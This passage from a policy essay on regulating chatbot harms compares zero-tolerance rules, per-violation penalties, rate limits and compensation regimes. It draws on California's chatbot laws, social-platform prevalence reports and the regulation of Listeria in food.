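The substitute was much worse for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large. WildChat has few such conversations, and about two-thirds of the sample had at most two user messages.

### Prevalence figures from social platforms

Social platforms already publish violation rates based on real use. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates prevalence, the share of content views that are of content that breaks the rules. Staff label a random sample of views, and for some rules the company samples more heavily where violations are likely. By this measure, hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of views on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020 and about 0.02% in early 2022. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view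 rate, which was 0.16% to 0.18% at the end of 2020.

These companies show that a large operator can count violations per view, sample fairly and publish the result regularly. Outsiders can also check some of the work. Meta hired the accounting firm EY, which concluded in 2022 that Meta had fairly stated its figures for the last quarter of 2021. Such an audit tests whether a company followed its own definitions. A chatbot law would have to set the definitions, because operators could otherwise lower their rates by narrowing them.

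The rates are also much higher than those a chatbot regulator might care about. Even 0.02% is 200 times the example service's rate. For rarer content, including terrorism and suicide, Meta has said it found too few violations to estimate prevalence and gave only an upper limit of 0.05%. By the rule of three, a sample of 6,000 views with no violations would support that limit. A chatbot operator would need a sample of replies 500 times as large, also with no violations, to support a limit of one in a million.

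### What each kind of rule requires

A rule's form determines what somebody has to measure, and whether that is the state or the operator.

| Rule | What somebody must prove | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | The state proves one violation | One genuine conversation | Most violations never come to light |
| Penalty for each violation | The state proves the number of violations | A search of the logs, or an estimate that a court accepts | False alarms inflate the count |
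| Rate limit | The state proves that the rate is too high | Total replies, a random sample, logs and the grader's error rates | Poor records help the operator |
| Rate-based safe harbour | The operator proves that the rate is low enough | The same data | The operator may choose an easy sample |
| Reasonable measures | The state or user proves that the measures were inadequate | Policies, test results and expert opinion | A court must decide what is adequate without a fixed number |

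Zero tolerance is the easiest rule to enforce once a violation is known. The state doesn't need a fair sample, so it can test the prompts most likely to cause violations. With ordinary prompts, it would need about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of catching a violation by the example service. If the risky thousandth of the service's traffic produces nine of its ten daily violations, about 3,300 prompts of that kind would be enough. Relying on complaints takes even less effort, though the state may need the operator's logs to show that a screenshot is real.

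A limit on the violation rate is practical if it is well above the rate that good operators achieve. With a limit of one in 100,000, a regulator needs 300,000 clean replies to confirm compliance, and the example service would produce a clean sample of that size 74% of the time. If the regulator checked 474,000 replies and allowed one violation, the service would pass 92% of the time. A service with ten times the permitted rate would average 47 violations in that larger sample and would almost certainly fail.

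Verifying a low rate is harder for small operators, because they need as many replies as large ones do. A startup with 10,000 replies a day would need all its traffic for a month to reach 300,000. It would need 300 days to show a rate of one in a million, and by then it would probably have changed models. A lawmaker could let such firms rely on the developer's measurements, but those may not reflect the effect of a startup's own instructions.

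The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. A thousand clean replies are consistent with any rate up to 0.3%. With only that evidence, the state can't prove that the rate exceeds one in 100,000 and the operator can't prove that it doesn't, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. Putting the burden on the operator gives it a reason to keep logs and collect more evidence.

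### What California will learn

California's laws will generate a lot of paperwork but won't produce a violation rate. Under SB 1119, whose final text GovBuddy reproduces, an operator that admits children must have an outside audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later. It must repeat the audit every two years, and before releasing a modified chatbot if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The four OpenAI models in the study by Williams and colleagues all came out in less than the two years between routine audits.

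The act contains two versions of the audit section. Which one applies depends on another bill, AB 1405. Under both, the auditor reports whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and describes the tests of its safeguards. The auditor may see any documentation reasonably necessary for that work, which could include test results and perhaps some logs. Neither version requires a random sample of conversations, a count of replies or an estimate of the grader's errors. The attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the full report for cause, and the public sees only a high-level summary.

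An earlier draft would have given outsiders more information. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the June version required yearly audits, an annual report from the attorney general and researcher access to anonymised audit data. It also required operators to delete children's conversations within 48 hours by default, which would have made violations harder to measure. The final act only stops the chatbot from drawing on past conversations by default, so operators can keep them for review. It also lets operators use children's data to protect user safety, which probably covers measuring violations.

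The act does require operators to preserve some conversations for at least three years. This duty applies when an operator has given notice of an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Those records could be decisive in a lawsuit over one child, but they can't show how often the chatbot fails because they leave out all the conversations that went well. The same is true of the complaints that the attorney general must start collecting by 2028.

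California's earlier act, SB 243, requires chatbot operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols on suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in crisis, if the software gets better at detecting them, or if it starts referring people who aren't in crisis, such as those asking about a film. To learn how often chatbots respond badly, the state would also need the number of conversations about suicide and a graded random sample of the replies, neither of which SB 243 requires.

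## Arguments for and against a tolerated rate

A legislature could require operators to measure their violation rates and penalise only those above a limit. The argument for such a rate-based standard has three premises:

1. At any cost society would accept, some violations remain.
2. Punishing operators for those violations does not make them more careful.
3. A measured limit separates careful operators from careless ones.

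If all three are true, penalties for every violation cost careful operators money without protecting anyone.

Amer and colleagues support the first premise for rules about meaning or effect. They want such a rule to state an error rate, a pattern of use and an adversary, and to name who reviews the errors. The reviewers need enough information, time and authority to change or suspend the system. Amer and colleagues do not argue that punishment is useless, and they call it a moral failure to use the impossibility of perfection as an excuse.

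*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) also starts from the premise that perfection is impossible. It proposes penalising "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Suppose a chatbot that sells hats claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind. If most similar chatbots would have described the hats more accurately, the claim is negligent. Because the chatbot is compared with other systems, a company can't excuse itself by choosing a weak model.

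This test applies to single statements, so it resembles negligence more than a rate limit. But to certify a whole system before release, Evans and colleagues suggest measuring how often it produces negligent falsehoods on average and how bad the worst ones are.

### Whether the premises hold

Evidence on current models supports the claim that some violations will remain, at least for rules that require judgement. The claim does not hold for a ban on printing one phone number, which a simple program can enforce.

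The claim that punishment achieves nothing is much weaker, because fines that match the harm lower violation rates in the penalty model. The operator also pays for violations that aren't worth preventing, but the state can't easily tell which those are. If the state stops fining them, it has to work out the best achievable rate itself and set the limit there. The claim is more convincing when a single violation can close the business.

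A limit identifies careful operators only if it applies to comparable conversations, because violation rates also depend on what users ask. The limit must also be high enough for a regulator to check whether operators meet it.

### Harm to particular people

A tolerated rate seems to permit harm to whoever receives the tolerated violations, and a chatbot's good average does not help someone who is injured by one. If the limit is one violation per 100,000 replies, a person who receives ten replies a day from a chatbot at that limit has about a 3.6% chance of receiving at least one violation in a year.

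One argument for a tolerated rate is that users accept a small risk in return for a useful service, as airline passengers do. This is reasonable for adults who know the risk, but much less convincing for children, or for a man who has never used the chatbot that falsely accuses him of a crime.

A better answer is to separate state penalties from the operator's liability to injured people. A law can keep every violation unlawful and let every injured person claim damages, but fine only operators whose violation rate exceeds the limit. The objection then applies only to laws that also remove the right to claim damages.

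### Totals that grow with the service

A tolerated rate of one violation per 100,000 replies would allow 36,500 violations a year for a service with 10 million replies a day, and 3.65 million for a service with a billion. The benefits also grow with volume, and the risk per reply stays the same. If the new users come from a chatbot that violates more often, total harm falls.

Whether the permitted rate should fall as a service grows depends on what safety costs. The penalty model assumes that each tenfold cut in violations costs a fixed amount per reply, as extra checkers would. The best rate is then the same for services of every size. But research that improves the model itself costs the same however many people use it. If each tenfold cut costs *K* dollars a year regardless of traffic, and each violation does harm *H*, the best number of violations a year is

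*Np* = *K*/(*H* ln 10).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of replies, so a service ten times as large should have a tenth of the violation rate and the same number of violations. Real operators have both kinds of cost, so their best rate falls with size, but less than proportionally. This is a good reason to set stricter limits for the largest services.

### Concentrated failures and diluted rates

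A service can meet its limit while failing one group badly. Suppose one in 100 of the example service's replies goes to a child in distress, and these replies account for half of the ten daily violations. The violation rate for these children is then one in 20,000, five times the limit of one in 100,000, even though the service's overall rate is one-tenth of the limit.

A separate limit for these children would reveal the problem. The operator may not know which users are in distress, so defining the group by the subject of the conversation would be more practical. The group would still include about 100,000 replies a day, enough for a regulator to test the limit within a few days.

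If some users are trying to cause harm, the expected loss can be large even when the average violation rate is very low. Amer and colleagues show that if a share *α* of uses is adversarial, a share *σ* of those succeeds, and each success causes a loss of at least *λ*, the expected loss per use is at least *ασλ*. Suppose one use in a million is an attempt to obtain weapon instructions, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and each success causes $1 billion of harm. The violation rate is one in a billion, but the expected loss is $1 per use.

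Harmless traffic can lower a violation rate without reducing the number of violations. Evans and colleagues warn that if evaluators divide falsehoods by the total number of claims, developers have a reason to add obviously true claims. They suggest combining several measures. For example, splitting each reply into two messages halves the rate per reply but not the rate per conversation, while encouraging users to start new conversations more often lowers only the rate per conversation. Adding unrelated conversations lowers both rates, so the law should count only relevant conversations.

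### Improvement below the limit

An operator whose violation rate is below the limit saves nothing in fines by lowering it further, and may even weaken its safeguards. At the penalty model's invented price of 0.01 cents per reply for each tenfold cut in the rate, the example service could save $365,000 a year by letting its rate rise from one in a million to one in 100,000. Its users would then receive 32,850 more violations a year, which would cause nearly $33 million of harm at $1,000 each.

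Paper mills stay well below their limits, partly to allow for random variation, but a large chatbot operator would need a much smaller margin. At this limit, the example service is allowed 3,000 violations in a 30-day month. If violations are independent, aiming for about 2,830 would keep the chance of exceeding 3,000 near one in 1,000. Clustered violations would require a larger margin.

The state can lower the limit as technology improves. Under the proposal by Evans and colleagues, this happens automatically, because evaluators compare each system with its contemporaries. But if every company profits from the same falsehood, their systems may all pass. Evaluators could build their own system for comparison, though Evans and colleagues admit this could be expensive. In a market with few operators, each might also hold back improvements that would bring a stricter limit. Making operators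 pay for the harm they cause below the limit avoids both problems.

### Listeria in ready-to-eat food

Food regulators have disagreed for decades about whether to tolerate small amounts of *Listeria monocytogenes* in food. The bacterium can grow in a refrigerator, and about one in five people who fall ill from it die. It is common in soil and water and can survive in a food factory for years.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a zero-tolerance policy for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* in ready-to-eat food. *Alternative approaches to the risk management of Listeria monocytogenes* (Farber, Zwietering and colleagues, 2021) traces the policy to an outbreak in the mid-1980s, when contaminated cheese caused 142 illnesses and 48 deaths. The tests available for dairy food at the time could detect the bacterium but not count it. The standard sample was supposed to be ten portions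 of 25 grams, but a typing error made it two.

In a draft policy, FDA (2008) proposed to act against food where *Listeria* can't grow, such as frozen or very acidic food, only if it contained at least 100 colony-forming units of the bacteria per gram (roughly 100 living bacteria). It dropped the proposal in 2017, after new outbreaks and research suggested that low doses could make very susceptible people ill.

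The European Union allows up to 100 units per gram in food where the bacterium can't grow. The same limit applies where it can grow, if the producer shows that levels will stay below 100 until the end of shelf life. Otherwise, tests must find none in 25 grams. FSAI's *What is Listeria monocytogenes*, a page from Ireland's food safety authority, explains that this stricter test used to apply only until the food left the manufacturer. Since July 2026, it has applied throughout the shelf life. ACMSF's *Opinion on proposed amendments to Listeria Regulation 2073/2005* (2025), from a committee of British scientific advisers, cites a reported rise in cases as one reason for the change.

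The European limit caps the level of contamination in a food, not the share of packages that may be contaminated. For chatbots, the closest equivalent is tolerating mild violations but not serious ones.

### How zero tolerance affects testing

The best argument against the American rule is that it discourages companies from looking for *Listeria*. *FDA's Listeria Prevention Public Meeting* (Henderson, 2026) describes a small factory that took about 300 samples a year and found no *Listeria*. Researchers then took 50 samples there and found three positives. If the factory's own samples had been positive at the same 6% rate, the chance of 300 clean ones would have been about one in 100 million. The factory was probably sampling in the wrong places. Martin Wiedmann, a food scientist at Cornell, told the meeting that if regulators overreact to positives, factories will "sample to not find".

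A rule that allows some contamination can also be harder to pass than one that allows none. At the same meeting, Donald Schaffner of Rutgers University argued that testing a larger sample with a small allowance can protect people better than testing a smaller sample with no allowance. For example, inspectors could test 20 portions and accept a batch if at most one has low-level contamination and none has a higher level. If 10% of the portions in a batch have low-level contamination, the batch passes this test 39% of the time, compared with 81% for a test that requires two clean portions. If only 1% do, it passes either test about 98% of the time.

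Chatbot operators are similarly tempted not to search their logs, because a search may produce evidence against them. A tolerated rate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An operator can still pass more easily by searching traffic where violations are rare, so the regulator should choose the sample.

### Whether zero tolerance prevents more illness

D’Ambrosio, Schirone and Paparella (2026), in *Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Foods*, report 3,041 confirmed European cases in 2024, or 0.69 per 100,000 people. The United States has about 1,250 cases a year, which is roughly 0.4 per 100,000. This looks like evidence for zero tolerance, but the comparison is weak:

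- Farber and colleagues found that rates in the United Kingdom, which followed the European rules, were similar to American ones from 2007 to 2018 and were steady or falling.
- The American rate fell by about half between 1998 and 2001, when zero tolerance was already in place. Farber and colleagues credit better controls in meat factories and recipes that slow the bacterium's growth.
- ECDC's *Serious Listeria infections rising in Europe, EU report warns*, a press release from the EU's disease agency, suggests that changing diets and an ageing population may explain part of Europe's increase.

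The most direct comparison is an Italian survey of 161 food plants, described by D'Ambrosio and colleagues. Some plants were authorised to export pork products to the United States and had to meet American requirements, while others sold only within the EU. The survey found no significant difference in consumers' exposure. That doesn't prove the two systems are equally safe, and D'Ambrosio and colleagues say the supposed superiority of zero tolerance still needs testing.

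The best case for zero tolerance is an outbreak involving ice cream, a frozen food in which *Listeria* can't grow. FDA's *Key Questions for 2026 Listeria monocytogenes Public Meeting and Docket* reports that 99.4% of the ice cream samples contained the bacteria. According to Farber and colleagues, only four of 2,320 samples had more than 100 bacteria per gram, so almost all would have met the European limit. The outbreak included five patients at a Kansas hospital.

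Farber and colleagues reply that the four patients whose diets are known had all drunk milkshakes made from the ice cream, in which the bacteria may have multiplied. Two of the eleven authors work for food industry bodies, which have an interest in a looser rule, but the small number of illnesses supports their position. Henderson reports an estimate of 15 million contaminated servings, while Farber and colleagues list ten illnesses from this outbreak and a related one.

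An FDA model reported by Henderson also suggests that low doses cause little of the total harm. It estimates that 99.96% of contaminated servings contain at most 10,000 bacteria, the number in a 100-gram serving at the European limit, and that these servings cause only about 3.5% of illnesses. A serving above that dose is about 70,000 times as likely to make someone ill as one below it. Low doses would account for about 42 of the 1,200 American cases in 2025, and those illnesses occurred despite zero tolerance.

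The evidence therefore supports concentrating on the most dangerous contamination, but it doesn't show that low levels are harmless to everyone.

### Limits that depend on severity, size and users

Legislators can combine a rate limit with other rules. Evans and colleagues want sanctions to rise sharply with the severity of a falsehood. They suggest scoring each claim's accuracy from 0 to 1 and weighting the claim by (1 − accuracy)ᵃ. If *a* is 1, two half-truths with a score of 0.5 count as much as one complete falsehood. If *a* is 10, it takes 1,024 such half-truths to equal one.

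The penalty model also implies that limits should tighten in proportion to harm. With its invented costs, the best rate is 1 in 23,000 for a violation that does $1 of harm and 1 in 23 billion for a violation that does $1 million. A regulator can easily check the higher rate but has no practical way to check the lower one. Rate limits are therefore most useful for mild and moderate violations. For the most serious ones, the law should respond to every violation that is discovered.

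A cap on the number of violations can prevent a growing service from causing unlimited harm. Suppose the law allows one violation in 100,000 replies, but no more than 10,000 a year. The cap affects only services with more than a billion replies a year. The example service, with 3.65 billion, would have to keep its rate no higher than one in 365,000. The law would have to count all services with the same owner together, or an operator could avoid the cap by splitting into several companies.

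Separate limits can protect vulnerable users. In a French study cited by Farber and colleagues, the 1% of people at highest risk had 43% of *Listeria* infections and 55% of the deaths. The European limit of 100 units per gram does not apply to food for infants or for special medical purposes. Children's accounts are a natural place for a stricter chatbot limit. But many people at high risk of listeriosis eat ordinary food, and many vulnerable adults use ordinary accounts, so the general limit must also be strict enough to protect them.

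A law can also apply a rate limit only to public penalties and require operators to compensate everyone they injure, even if they stay within the limit. Careful operators then avoid fines but still pay for the injuries they cause, which gives them a reason to keep improving. The main weakness is that victims have to discover what happened and prove that the reply caused their injury. Hardly anyone will sue over small harms, such as those from flattery.

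### Four regimes applied to two services

A small service that sends 10,000 replies a day and has a violation rate of one in 10,000 has 365 violations a year. That is a tenth of the example service's 3,650, although the small service sends only a thousandth as many replies.

Assume that one violation in 100 injures someone, with an average loss of $100,000, and that the others do no harm. The average harm is then $1,000 per violation, and the two services together injure about 40 people a year. Assume also that the state finds every violation and that every injured person can prove the loss. The four regimes are:

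- **Per-output penalty:** the operator pays the state $1,000 for every violation.
- **Reasonable measures:** the operator compensates injured people only if its safeguards were inadequate. A court accepts the example service's safeguards but not the small service's.
- **Rate limit:** the operator pays the state $1,000 for each violation above a rate of one in 100,000.
- **Mixed regime:** the operator pays the same penalty above the limit, and also compensates everyone it injures.

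This table shows the yearly payments before either operator changes its safeguards.

| Regime | Example service pays | Small service pays | People who receive compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-output penalty | $3.65 million to the state | $365,000 to the state | None |
| Reasonable measures | Nothing | $365,000 to injured people | About 4 |
| Rate limit | Nothing | $328,500 to the state | None |
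| Mixed regime | $3.65 million to injured people | $365,000 to injured people and $328,500 to the state | About 40 |

The example service pays the same amount under the per-output penalty and the mixed regime, but the money goes to the people the service injured only under the mixed regime. Under the reasonable-measures rule, nine in ten injured people receive nothing because they happened to use the more careful service.

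The next table shows how many violations would remain each year after both operators adjusted, using the penalty model's costs. It assumes that the small service matches the example service's rate under the reasonable-measures rule, and that both services let their rates settle at the limit under the rate limit alone.

| Regime | Example service | Small service |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjusting | 3,650 | 365 |
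| Per-output penalty | 159 | 0.16 |
| Reasonable measures | 3,650 | 3.65 |
| Rate limit | 36,500 | 36.5 |
| Mixed regime | 159 | 0.16 |

The rate limit alone cuts the small service's violation rate by 90% but raises the example service's tenfold. Total violations rise from about 4,000 to 36,500 because the example service produces most of the replies. Reputation and competition would probably keep its rate from rising that much, but the fines would not. The small service's figures are too optimistic under the two strictest regimes because they leave out the fixed cost of setting up safeguards.

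The mixed regime works much less well if few injured people claim compensation. If one in ten claims, the example service expects to pay $100 per violation and settles at 1,585 violations a year, and nine in ten of its victims receive nothing. The per-output penalty has the same weakness if the state finds only one violation in ten. If one injured person in 1,000 claims, compensation provides almost no incentive, and the rate limit keeps the example service from exceeding 36,500 violations.

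The small service may also be unable to pay. Four injuries in a year would cost it $400,000, and its victims would receive little if it went bankrupt. A law could require operators to carry insurance. An insurer that based premiums on the measured violation rate would have to charge the small service about 10 cents per reply to cover claims, and the example service 0.1 cents. The small service would then have a strong reason to improve before it injured anyone.
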